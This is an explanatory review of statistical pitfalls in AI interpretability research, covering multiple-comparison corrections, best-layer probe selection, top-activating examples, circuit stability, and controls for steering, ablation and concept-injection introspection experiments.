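Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They showed it photographs of people in social situations, asked it what the people were feeling, and found small regions of its brain that appeared to respond. A typical scan divides the brain into about 130,000 small cubes, called voxels, and the analysis tests each one separately. If no voxel responds, testing at the 5% level would still give about 6,500 false positives, and testing at the 0.1% level would give about 130.

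As *Go Figure* points out, Bennett and colleagues used the salmon to argue for correcting for the number of tests, though it is often misquoted as proof that brain scanning is unreliable. When they applied the correction, no active clusters remained. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites an earlier count in which 41% of 241 studies from 2007–2012 reported no formal correction.

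### The salmon's counterpart in BERT

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* deliberately repeats the mistake. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT with random weights and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then computed the principal components at each layer (the directions along which the activations vary most) and tested whether each one correlated with the review's sentiment. Some correlations were "significant" at the 5% level.

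Suppose such an analysis covers 13 sets of activations (the embeddings and BERT's 12 layers) with 20 components in each, which makes 13 × 20 = 260 tests. If no component is related to sentiment, there will be 260 × 0.05 = 13 false positives on average. If the tests were also independent, the chance of getting no false positives would be 0.95²⁶⁰, or about 1 in 600,000.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests:

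0.05 / 260 ≈ 0.0002

The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. With this threshold, the chance of any false positive is therefore at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. However, the stricter threshold also makes real effects harder to detect. With 300 sentences, a correlation of about 0.11 passes the uncorrected test, but the corrected test requires about 0.21. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the reported results, which may suit a search through thousands of SAE entries better.

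Correction only deals with chance correlations. Unlike the dead salmon, a random BERT has activations that carry some information about the words in a review. With enough sentences, any resulting correlations with sentiment would survive correction, and researchers would need the randomisation test described earlier to see that they didn't come from training.

The correction also has to count every test the researchers ran, including those they left out of the paper. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of an experiment with three factors, which has a 30% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.30) because it has seven possible effects, three main effects and four interactions. An interpretability researcher who tries a few token positions and prompt wordings soon reaches seven tests.

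### The best layer

Probing studies often train a probe at every layer and report the most accurate one. Suppose a model has 32 layers, none of them contains any information about the label, and the test set has 100 items, half of them positive. Each probe's score is then like the number of heads in 100 coin tosses, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The highest of 32 independent scores is on average about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean:

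expected best accuracy ≈ 50% + 2.07 × 5% ≈ 60%

A single useless probe reaches 60% only about 3% of the time, so a researcher who forgets about the other 31 would consider this result significant. More test items reduce the problem:

| Test items | Expected accuracy of the best of 32 useless probes |
|---|---|
| 100 | 60% |
| 400 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 51% |

Picking the best layer also inflates the scores of good probes. If the true accuracy were 80% at every layer, the best of 32 independent scores, each on 100 items, would be about 88%.

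Real layers are far from independent. Each one adds to the vector from the layer before, and researchers test all the probes on the same items, so neighbouring probes tend to make the same mistakes. The inflation is therefore smaller than it would be with independent probes, and if all 32 probes gave identical answers there would be none. For example, Noël's correction for choosing the best layer barely changed the published correlation he applied it to. But researchers usually choose more than the layer. They may also use the same scores to pick the token position, the type of probe and the strength of regularisation.

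Researchers can avoid this problem by making all these choices on one set of data and reporting the accuracy on another. If there is too little data for that, they can shuffle the labels many times, repeat the whole procedure each time, including the choice of layer, and compare the best real score with the best scores from the shuffled labels.

A separate test set gives a fair estimate of the chosen probe's accuracy, but it doesn't show that the chosen layer is better than the others. At 80% accuracy on 100 items, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so a two-point lead for layer 17 over layer 16 is very weak evidence that the concept is located at layer 17. Researchers who make claims about location should report the scores for all layers and the uncertainty in the differences between them.

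### Top-activating examples

Researchers often name a neuron or an SAE entry by reading the texts on which it is most active. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this for the final layer of BERT, where each activation has 768 numbers, and they treated each number as a neuron. As the activation for a sentence, they used the one at a special token that BERT places at the start. They had 624,712 sentences from four sources:

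- 164,246 questions from the website Quora
- 58,645 Wikipedia passages from QNLI, a question-answering dataset
- 203,736 other passages from Wikipedia
- 198,085 sentences from online novels

The top-activating sentences for neuron 221 followed a different pattern in each dataset. On the Quora questions, they asked about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. On QNLI, they began with dates and described events, such as plans for a football stadium or an air battle in 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Each list alone would have supported a confident label, but the three labels would have differed.

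To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for patterns in each set of ten sentences. Some sets held the ten sentences that most activated a randomly chosen neuron, some held the ten that scored highest along a random direction, and some held ten random sentences from one dataset. The annotators knew which dataset a set came from but not how its sentences had been chosen.

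| Set of ten sentences | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron (25 sets) | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction (33 sets) | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences (29 sets) | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Random sentences showed far fewer patterns than the top sentences did, so the patterns are not just imagined. But the top sentences for random directions showed patterns as often as those for neurons, so a coherent list of top sentences is no evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit. The patterns also depended on the data, and the average neuron had 2.5 different ones across the four datasets.

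Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, and a linear classifier could easily separate most of them. A neuron's top ten sentences from one dataset may not be extreme by the standards of another. When they compared pairs of datasets, the activation ranges of the two top tens overlapped only 38% of the time.

This explains why the patterns differ. To explain why there are patterns at all, they point to the way BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences at the far end of any direction tend to be neighbours, so they will have something in common even if the direction has no meaning. To test this, they measured how closely the similarities among the top sentences matched those between each top sentence and its nearest neighbours. The match was better for directions where annotators had seen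 a pattern (0.026 against 0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1, p = 0.0004). They conclude that the patterns come mainly from these neighbourhoods, but that seems too strong because both values are close to 0.

A few unusual sentences also appear in the top ten for many neurons. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric, full of nested quotation marks, was in the top ten for 56 neurons. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the rest filled 48% of all the top-ten places. The illusion persisted when the researchers removed these outliers, so they do not fully explain it.

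The last cause is annotator error. One annotator recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets, while another found 23 in 40.

Using the whole range of activations, the researchers found that some neurons did have a stable relationship with particular words. They sorted the sentences in each dataset into five equal groups by activation and counted 915 common tokens in each group. For 1.9% of neuron–token pairs, the count rose or fell steadily across the five groups in all four datasets. By chance, a steady trend would appear in one dataset with probability 2/5!, or 1.7%, and in four independent datasets for about one pair in 13 million. The tokens in the steady pairs were mostly ordinary words such as "can" and "is", which would have been hard to notice in ten sentences about songs.

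The study covers one old model, and the researchers looked at earlier layers only informally. Still, its main recommendation, to check an interpretation on several datasets, takes little effort to follow. Reading texts from the middle of the activation range also helps, since the ten Quora questions with the highest activations make up only 0.006% of that dataset.

### Testing a description on the wrong examples

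Even when researchers score a description by how well it predicts a neuron's activity on other inputs, their choice of inputs can let a bad description pass. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the pets (the dogs and the cat). If researchers look only at the pictures that activate it, "animal" and "pet" both get a perfect score. They need the bear, the monkey and the flamingo to tell the two descriptions apart.

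A common compromise is top-and-random sampling, where half the test inputs are highly activating and the other half are random. When the concept is rare, the random half rarely supplies the missing counterexamples. Suppose a neuron is active on exactly the inputs that show dogs, which are 0.2% of the data, and the sample has 25 of those inputs and 25 random ones. A description that is too broad will look perfect unless one of the random inputs fits the description but doesn't activate the neuron.

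| Share of inputs that fit the description | Chance that the sample has no counterexample | Correlation with the neuron on all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (correct) | – | 1.00 |
| 0.4% | 95% | 0.71 |
| 1% | 82% | 0.45 |
| 5% | 29% | 0.20 |

A description that covers five times as many inputs as it should would usually get a perfect score on the sample, although its correlation across the whole dataset is only 0.45.

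Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two sanity checks and applied them to 18 evaluation metrics. The extra-labels test doubles the number of inputs labeled as examples of the concept by adding random ones, and the missing-labels test removes half of the labels at random. Either change makes a correct description worse, so its score on a usable metric should fall. In the extra-labels test on real neurons in vision and language models, the ordinary correlation fell for 99.9% of neurons, but the correlation computed with top-and-random sampling fell for only 60%.

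The sampling also mattered for neurons whose function was already known, such as those in a classifier's final layer. The task was to rank correct descriptions above incorrect ones, with 1 as a perfect score. Correlation over all the inputs scored 0.88, and the top-and-random version scored 0.66. (They chose each metric's settings on 5% of the neurons and reported results for the other 95%, which avoids the best-layer problem.)

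Correlation, F1, intersection over union, cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve passed both checks. Passing is a minimum requirement, because a description could have an excellent F1 score on Quora questions and still fail on novels.

Random sampling is inefficient for rare features, since only about two in 1,000 random inputs would activate the dog neuron. Researchers can detect an overly broad description with fewer inputs by searching for ones that fit the description, whatever their activation. But these inputs alone would not reveal a description that is too narrow. Every dog picture also activates a pet neuron, for example, so "dog" would look like a perfect description of that neuron. Researchers therefore need to choose some inputs by description and others by activation.

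### Circuits that change with the prompts

Circuit discovery involves a much larger selection, since it keeps a few dozen connections out of thousands. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the importance of each connection from a gradient:

importance ≈ gradient of the task score × change in the activation between two inputs

A refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. Researchers then combine the estimates across many prompts and keep the highest-scoring connections.

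Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits vary with the prompts used to find them. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: indirect object identification, subject–verb agreement, and "greater-than", where the model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. They resampled the prompts 100 times with replacement (the bootstrap) and searched for a circuit each time. They compared pairs of circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

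The average index was 0.56, which means that two circuits of 25 connections would share about 18 of them. The Llama circuits varied more than those from GPT-2 small. The average was 0.79 with newly generated prompts and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts. New prompts therefore changed the circuits less than resampling did, which is odd because the bootstrap is supposed to imitate drawing new data. The averages may not be comparable, though, since at least the paraphrasing experiment left out subject–verb agreement.

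Part of the variation comes from the model itself. Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small for every prompt, and its standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP's estimates, it was often larger than the mean. Averaging over 100 prompts makes the error of the mean ten times smaller, but a connection whose average effect is close to the cutoff can still appear in one circuit and not in the next.

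### Circuits that change with the settings

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and changed the settings. The table shows seven circuits for the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model. The reference is the "median" circuit of the seven. The numbers of shared connections are calculated from the circuits' sizes and the Jaccard index. The error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's output differs from the model's.

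| Method | Scores combined by | Removed activations replaced with | Connections | Shared with reference | Jaccard | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, inputs (reference) | Sum | Average | 28 | 28 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Corrupted input | 16 | 16 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Average by position | 33 | 14 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Median | Corrupted input | 10 | 3 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
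| EAP-IG, activations | Sum | Corrupted input | 17 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| EAP | Sum | Corrupted input | 23 | 15 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Two-point average | Sum | Corrupted input | 16 | 13 | 0.42 | 0.20 |

Méloux and colleagues describe the circuit with a Jaccard index of 0.09 as almost disjoint from the reference, which is fair because the two circuits share only three connections. But the index can exaggerate disagreement. The circuit with an index of 0.57 lies entirely inside the reference and is just smaller. Three of the six alternatives share most of their connections with the reference, so there may be a stable core, a possibility the researchers also raise.

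All five circuits that used activations from the corrupted input had an error of 0.20, although they had between 10 and 23 connections and some barely overlapped. On indirect object identification, the same five settings all gave 0.69, with circuits of 3 to 12 connections. The error seems to depend more on the replacement activations than on the circuit, and an empty circuit might have scored the same. If so, these searches didn't find working circuits, and the differences between their results are weak evidence about circuits that do work.

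### Comparing a circuit with random ones

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) provide the missing kind of baseline in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, which tests six published circuits. Four came from trained transformers. The circuits for identifying indirect objects and for greater-than comparisons are in GPT-2 small, and those for induction and for completing Python documentation are in smaller models. The other two came from networks compiled from programs, so the true circuits were known.

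The comparison used 100 random circuits, each built by tracing random paths from the model's input to its output until it had enough connections. The test was whether the published circuit reproduced the model's behaviour better than at least 90% of all such random circuits would. To pass at the 5% significance level, the published circuit has to beat at least 96 of the 100.

The indirect-object and greater-than circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's connections. The other two trained circuits passed against random circuits with 30%. Passing against large random circuits is easier than it sounds, because most of them fail for lack of something essential. If a task needs 20 particular connections and a random circuit keeps each with probability 0.9, it keeps all 20 only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Shi and colleagues therefore also calculated how often a random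 circuit contains the whole published one. If the published circuit is what matters, a random circuit should match it about that often. The induction circuit fitted this expectation better than the documentation circuit.

Comparing the published circuit with random ones is also too easy a test, because researchers selected the published circuit for its performance. A search that fitted only the quirks of its prompts would still find a circuit that beats random ones on those prompts, just as the best of 32 useless probes beats a typical one. A stricter control would test the circuit on new prompts, or run the same search on a network with random weights and compare the two resulting circuits.

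Shi and colleagues also ran three demanding tests without a set of rival circuits:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model outperform each other about equally often.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the performance of the rest is unrelated to the model's performance.
- **Minimality:** every connection matters more than connections added at random.

Both compiled circuits passed all three tests. The induction circuit passed independence and minimality, the documentation circuit passed only minimality, and the two GPT-2 circuits passed none. A pass on equivalence or independence means only that the test found no significant difference, so a circuit can pass more easily when there is too little data. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their tests miss a real difference.

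The minimality test examines every connection in the circuit, so it uses the Bonferroni correction to avoid declaring some unnecessary by chance. In the two GPT-2 circuits, connections were then deleted starting with the least important. About half of the greater-than circuit and a fifth of the indirect-object circuit could be removed with little effect on performance.

Measuring the damage from removing a circuit was a less reliable test. Removing any of the four trained circuits did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size drawn from the rest of the model. But for the two GPT-2 circuits, replacing only the circuit's activations with those from a corrupted input did more damage than replacing every activation in the model. Some of the remaining components may push the output towards the wrong answer when the circuit no longer counteracts them.

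### Reporting the uncertainty

Méloux and colleagues recommend that every paper on a circuit report the average Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap samples and the variation in the circuit's error. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, which their own average of 0.56 would not meet. Reporting how often each connection appears would also be useful, since the index treats all connections alike. A single average might not distinguish a circuit in which 15 connections appear in nearly every sample and another 15 appear only in some from one in which all 30 appear in half the samples.

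The bootstrap captures only the variation due to the choice of prompts, so papers should also report results under other reasonable settings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that resampling can reuse saved activations, so it takes little compute even for large models. It also asks researchers to disclose how they narrowed the candidate explanations, because that restriction is an assumption rather than a finding. For a probe, that means stating how many layers, positions and settings they tried. For a neuron, it means naming the dataset, explaining how they picked the examples, and showing a random sample of activating texts next to the top ten.

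Researchers can search as many layers and neurons as they like for a hypothesis, as long as they test it on data they did not use to choose it. A circuit that is stable under resampling may still be one of several that explain the behaviour equally well, and more resampling cannot distinguish between them.

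## Interventions that affect everything

An ablation or steering vector that disturbs the whole model will change the behaviour under study. If removing part of a network makes the network worse at arithmetic, that part may have been doing arithmetic, or the removal may have made the network worse at everything.

Large interventions are especially likely to cause broad damage because most transformers rescale the vector at each position to a standard length before each attention and MLP step. Suppose an activation has length 10 and a researcher adds a steering vector of length 50 at right angles to it. The sum has length √(10² + 50²) ≈ 51. After rescaling, the activation's original contents have 10/51, or about 20%, of their usual strength, regardless of what the steering vector represents. Such inputs also did not occur in training, so training has not shaped how the later layers respond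 to them.

Ablation can have a similar effect. A head or MLP often contributes to many tasks. Removing its output may also give later layers combinations of values that never occurred in training. How unusual these combinations are depends partly on what researchers replace the output with, which the next section covers.

Severe damage is easy to see. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added vectors for various words to the activations of Anthropic's Claude models. At high strengths, the models showed what Lindsey calls "brain damage". With a strong vector for "vegetables", a model answered an unrelated question with "fruits and vegetables are good for me", and stronger vectors often produced garbled text. Milder damage can lower a score without such obvious signs.

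### Measuring specificity

Suppose ablating a few attention heads lowers a model's score on arithmetic questions from 70% to 45%. On its own, this looks like good evidence that the heads do arithmetic. But the same ablation lowers the score on an unrelated grammar test from 90% to 62%. Specificity is the effect on the target task minus the average effect on matched tasks:

specificity = (70 − 45) − (90 − 62) = 25 − 28 = −3

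The ablation hurt grammar slightly more than arithmetic, so the drop of 25 points is no evidence for an arithmetic mechanism.

The result can depend on the scale used to measure performance. Suppose the arithmetic questions have four options and the grammar questions have two, so guessing scores 25% on arithmetic and 50% on grammar.

| Measure of the drop | Arithmetic | Grammar | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
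| Percentage points | 25 | 28 | −3 |
| Share of the original score | 36% | 31% | +5 |
| Share of the original score above chance | 56% | 70% | −14 |

A researcher who used only the middle row could report a small specific effect. Researchers can avoid most of this ambiguity by comparing tasks that have the same format and number of options, similar length, and similar scores before the intervention. They should also use several such tasks, since any one may be unusually robust or fragile.

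Even if specificity is low, the heads may still have a role in arithmetic. They could do something that both tasks need, such as tracking word order. In that case the claim should be about word order.

### Double dissociation

An ablation can also hurt one task more than others just because that task breaks more easily. Suppose an arithmetic problem takes ten steps and a grammar question takes one, and the ablation lowers the success rate of every step from 99% to 95%. Accuracy on grammar falls by 4 points. Accuracy on arithmetic falls from 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% to 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%, a drop of about 30 points. The specificity would be about 26 points even though the ablation damaged every step equally.

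Neuropsychologists have the same problem when they infer what a brain region does from the effects of an injury. Their usual remedy is a double dissociation, which requires another intervention with the opposite pattern:

| | Arithmetic | Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 70% | 90% |
| Heads A removed | 45% | 88% |
| Heads B removed | 69% | 62% |

If arithmetic were simply more fragile, removing heads B should have hurt arithmetic at least as much as grammar. This pattern is therefore good evidence that the two tasks depend on at least partly different components. Researchers should confirm the pattern on questions they did not use to choose the heads.

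### Matched random controls

A more common control is to repeat the intervention with a vector of the same length in a random direction. If steering along an "anger" direction changes the model's replies and steering along a random direction doesn't, the vector's length alone can't explain the change. As with null models, researchers should use many random directions instead of one.

But random directions can be too weak a control. A network's activations tend to vary mostly along a small share of directions. Suppose the later layers respond mainly to 100 of 3,584 dimensions. On average, 100/3,584, or 2.8%, of a random vector's squared length lies in those dimensions, so its component there is about 17% of the vector's length. A vector computed from real activations might lie almost entirely within those 100 dimensions. It would then disturb them about six times as strongly as a random vector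 of equal length, even if it had nothing to do with the task.

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) found a case where this matters. They studied function vectors, which are steering vectors meant to make a model perform a task without instructions. To build one, researchers give a model prompts with worked examples of the task, such as "dog → perro", and average the outputs of the attention heads that contribute most. The test prompts had the same examples with shuffled answers ("dog → gato"), so they no longer demonstrated the task, and the function vector was supposed to restore the model's performance on it.

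Each intervention was scored by how much it raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to an alternative, divided by the gain from a reference intervention. The reference replaced the last token's activation with the one from the unshuffled prompt, at the chosen layer and every later one. A score of 0 means no improvement on average, and 1 means as much improvement as the reference. Each model was tested on one task with 64 new prompts.

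| Intervention at one layer | Llama, English to Spanish | Qwen, present to past tense |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector | 0.824 | 0.544 |
| Structured directions of equal length | −0.316 to 0.085, including the random one | 0.612 to 0.665 |
| Random direction of equal length | in the range above | 0.175 |
| Function vector, shortened to natural size | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| Activation from the unshuffled prompt | −0.015 | 0.014 |

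With only the random control, the Qwen function vector would have passed, since its effect was three times as large as the control's. The structured directions show that its effect was not specific. Two of the three came from the difference between the unshuffled and shuffled prompts, so they carried information about the same task, and their success isn't surprising. But the third was a function vector for a different task, and it also did better than the vector for the correct task. The score also rises when the alternative becomes less likely, so a direction could score well without helping the model form a past tense.

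In Llama, the function vector beat all four comparison directions, which is much better evidence of specificity. But the function vectors were 26 times as long in Llama, and 77 times as long in Qwen, as the typical difference between the activations for the two kinds of prompt. When Shih and colleagues shortened the vectors to that natural size, steering had almost no effect. They also chose each task, layer and strength because steering worked well there, so the results don't show how often function vectors are specific.

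Directions fitted to scrambled labels, as in Eftekharizadeh's experiment on planted cues, are another demanding control.

### An ablation that passed its control

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, gave Llama-3.3-70B 100 requests with a mildly awkward premise, such as writing a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. Llama answered 58 of them and met the other 42 with a clarifying question. Subtracting the average activation for the answered requests from the average for the others gave a direction v at layer 40. With v scaled to length 1, the ablation removed it from the activation h at all 80 layers:

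h ← h − (h · v)v

Jalal-Kamali fitted the direction on half of the requests, tested it on the other half, and then swapped the halves. The table shows how many of the 50 test requests led to a clarifying question.

| | No ablation | Fitted direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First split | 21 | 9 | 19 |
| Second split | 23 | 5 | 23 |

In the first split, 14 requests changed from a question to an answer and 2 changed the other way. In the second, 18 changed to an answer and none changed the other way. Removing the random direction did alter the wording of 42 of the 50 replies in the first split and 44 in the second, so it had some effect.

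Removing the random direction was probably a much gentler edit, though. Llama's activations have 8,192 dimensions, and an activation typically extends along a random direction by only about 1/√8,192, or 1%, of its length. Any two directions of length 1 are "of equal norm", so matching norms doesn't ensure that removing them deletes similar amounts. Removing the fitted direction changed the wording of all 50 replies in both splits, which also suggests a larger edit. A fairer control would be a direction along which the activations vary as much as they do along the fitted one, or a direction fitted to an unrelated contrast, such as formal versus casual requests.

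Steering gives some further evidence against general damage. Adding the direction raised the share of clarifying questions from 40% to as much as 86%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 0%, whereas general damage would be more likely to push the rate the same way in both cases. The replies also remained fluent, even though the strongest vectors were about as long as the activations themselves. The main gap is that the experiment has no unrelated tasks, so it is unclear whether Llama lost a tendency to ask about awkward requests or became less able to notice ambiguity of any kind.

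### Can models detect injected concepts?

A broad effect is hardest to exclude when the behaviour under study is a simple "yes". Lindsey wanted to know whether language models can report on their own internal states, and tested this by placing a known concept in the activations:

1. Record the activation at the end of the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtract the average activation for other words.
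2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on half of the trials.
3. Add the vector for "dust" at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply.
4. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

A reply counted as a success if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the detection before mentioning the concept. The last condition excludes replies in which the model writes an odd word and then infers from it that something has happened. Across 50 randomly chosen words, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported an injected thought.

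The trials without an injection also had no disturbance, so they show that the model doesn't report injected thoughts by default, but not that it recognises them when they occur. Both parts of a successful reply, the "yes" and the named concept, could have a simpler cause. The disturbance might make "yes" more likely on any question, and a vector for "dust" makes a model more likely to write about dust.

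Lindsey therefore injected the same vectors and asked unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no". The rate of "yes" didn't increase. Concept vectors worked at strength 2, but random vectors had no effect until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and at that length the model reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials. Vectors pointing the opposite way from a concept worked about as well as concept vectors when injected at strength 4, which suggests that the report doesn't depend much on the vector's meaning.

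Another result looks more like a bias. When the model was asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without an explanation of the experiment, injection raised the share of affirmative replies from 20% to 42%. Only 2 of the 50 replies suggested any awareness of the injected concept.

### Why a confident "no" is a weak control

Whether a bias is visible depends on how sure the model is beforehand. If p is the probability of "yes", its logit is

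ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose an injection adds 2 to the logit of every yes/no question. This multiplies the odds p / (1 − p) by e² ≈ 7.4, with the following results:

| Probability of "yes" before | After |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0007 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 |

When the model is undecided, the bias produces 38 more "yes" answers in every 100. When the question is whether humans can breathe underwater, it produces 6 more in every 10,000, too few for an experiment of ordinary size to detect. Questions whose answer is obviously "yes" are equally insensitive to the bias.

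This weakens Lindsey's control, which counted answers. Suppose Opus 4.1 had a 1% chance of answering "yes" to the detection question without an injection, which is consistent with seeing no "yes" in 100 trials. A shift of 3.2 logits would raise that chance to 20%. On a control question where the chance of "yes" was 0.01%, the same shift would raise it to only 0.25%. The control rules out a very large general bias toward "yes", but not one of the size needed here.

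Researchers can get around this by using control questions on which the model starts out about as unsure as on the detection question. If they have access to the model's probabilities, they can also compare the shifts directly:

specificity = logit shift on the detection question − logit shift on the control question

### A small model with nothing but the bias

Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) made this comparison in Llama-3.1-8B in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*. They injected concepts at eight layers and five strengths. For each of the 40 settings, they measured how far the injection shifted the model from "No" towards "Yes" on a question about injected thoughts, and on questions such as "Is the Moon made of green cheese?"

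The two shifts were practically the same in every setting. Their correlation was 0.999, and the average difference was −0.006 logits, with a spread of 0.033. The small difference matters more than the correlation, which would also be high if the control questions always shifted a tenth as far. Godet had earlier found similar shifts in Mistral-22B when the control question was whether 1+1=3, as Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*.

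The paper by Hahami and colleagues contradicts itself about this experiment. An appendix gives the same two figures for a different set of layers and strengths, and concludes that the "Yes" answers do reflect genuine sensitivity to the injection. The main text has the better interpretation, because answers to both kinds of question shifted equally, as they would under a general bias, but the duplicated figures are a reason for caution.

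They suggest that the bias may not arise in much larger models, because Lindsey found no increase in "yes" answers. A simpler explanation is that Lindsey counted answers while they measured logits, so a bias could have been present in both experiments but visible only in the logits.

To avoid the bias, Hahami and colleagues also tried a task where a general push towards "Yes" can't help. They showed the model ten sentences, injected a concept into one of them and asked which one. At the best layer and strength, the untrained 8B model was right 100% of the time, but its average over all settings was 16.8%, where chance is 10%. We would expect that average if one setting in 13 were perfect and the rest were at chance.

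A perfect score is too high to be luck, so the model can sometimes locate the injection, though it may not recognise it as an injection. An unusual vector could draw attention to its sentence, and the model would then complete "SENTENCE" with that sentence's number. A useful control would ask a different question, such as which sentence mentions a king when none does, and check whether the model still picks the injected sentence. In a related task, identifying the stronger of two injections, the three untrained Llama models averaged 30%, 42% and 44%, below the 50% expected by chance. The design of that task cancelled out any preference for one position.

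### Questions the model is unsure about

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) used controls with a wider range of starting probabilities. They injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed an earlier part of the conversation, and stopped before asking about them, so the model had to rely on traces of the injection in its stored activations. They read the probability of "yes" directly instead of sampling replies.

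The result depended heavily on the prompt. With a plain description of the experiment, injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also contained a document arguing that language models can introspect, injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. The table compares this 39.1-point increase with the largest shifts on the control questions.

| Question | Example | Largest shift in "yes" |
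|---|---|---|
| About the injection | Do you detect an injected thought? | 39.1 points |
| Obvious yes or no | Can humans breathe underwater? | under 0.2 |
| Ambiguous | Does pineapple belong on pizza? | 8.0 |
| Confusing | Do snakes have eyelids? | 25.8 |

The obvious questions are almost no use for detecting a uniform bias. Going from 0.8% to 39.9% takes a shift of about 4.4 logits, and the same shift would raise a probability of 0.001% by only 0.08 percentage points. The ambiguous questions are a much better test, because that shift would raise a probability of 50% to almost 99%. The observed change was at most 8 percentage points, which is decent evidence against a uniform bias of the required size. Separate results for each question would make the evidence stronger, because there were only six questions and an average of 50% could come from several confident answers in opposite directions.

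The shifts on the confusing questions are harder to dismiss, because in several conditions they were larger than the shift on the question about injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge that injection may interact with uncertainty, and that a diffuse disturbance might affect introspective questions more than factual ones.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues regard the model's ability to name the concept as better evidence. When the model was given a numbered list of nine concepts, its predictions carried up to 1.66 bits of information about which one they had injected, out of a possible 3.17. Random noise couldn't produce this result. But the vector for "death" may simply leave a trace that makes the model most likely to pick "death" from the list. Identification was also best under a prompt where detection was at chance, so the model can identify a concept even when it can't reliably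 detect an injection. They accept that their evidence doesn't establish that the model monitors its own states.

### A control that changed two things

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts in two of the largest open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported an injected thought in 4% to 54% of coherent replies, depending on the layer, and never in 30 trials without an injection. They found little general bias towards "yes" on factual questions. Steering even seemed to make "yes" less likely for two questions that Qwen had answered with "yes" when asked once without steering, with rates of 54% and 52% under steering.

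They then wrote questions that resembled the original prompt more closely. In one, a researcher claimed to be able to give the model hands it could feel and to do so on half of the trials. With an injection at layer 30, Qwen reported having hands 29% of the time. It answered "yes" 16% of the time when they asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

At this layer the rate for the real question was higher, averaging 54% over all strengths. Lederman and Mahowald take the difference as evidence of introspection, but the percentages alone can't support that. The odds at 54% are about three times the odds at 29%, so the same logit shift would produce both rates if Qwen without an injection were three times as likely to report a thought as to report hands, say 0.3% against 0.1%. Thirty trials are far too few to rule this out.

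Their measurements inside the model are more convincing. They applied the model's final prediction step to its intermediate activations and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". On detection trials where Qwen and Llama still answered "no", injection often raised the ratio of "yes" to "no" by a factor of 10 to 1,000 in the middle layers. On the factual questions, it mostly left the ratio unchanged or lowered it. The ratio can shift even when the final answer stays the same, so this is good evidence against a bias towards "yes" on all questions, though it doesn't address the questions about hands and cows.

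Another control led them to revise their conclusion. They showed the model a transcript of the experiment and asked whether the *other* model in it had received an injection. The steered model had no evidence about this, yet at many layers it answered "yes" about as often as it did for itself. At some early layers, it answered "yes" much less often for the other model. An earlier version of the paper interpreted that gap as evidence that the model had direct access to its own state.

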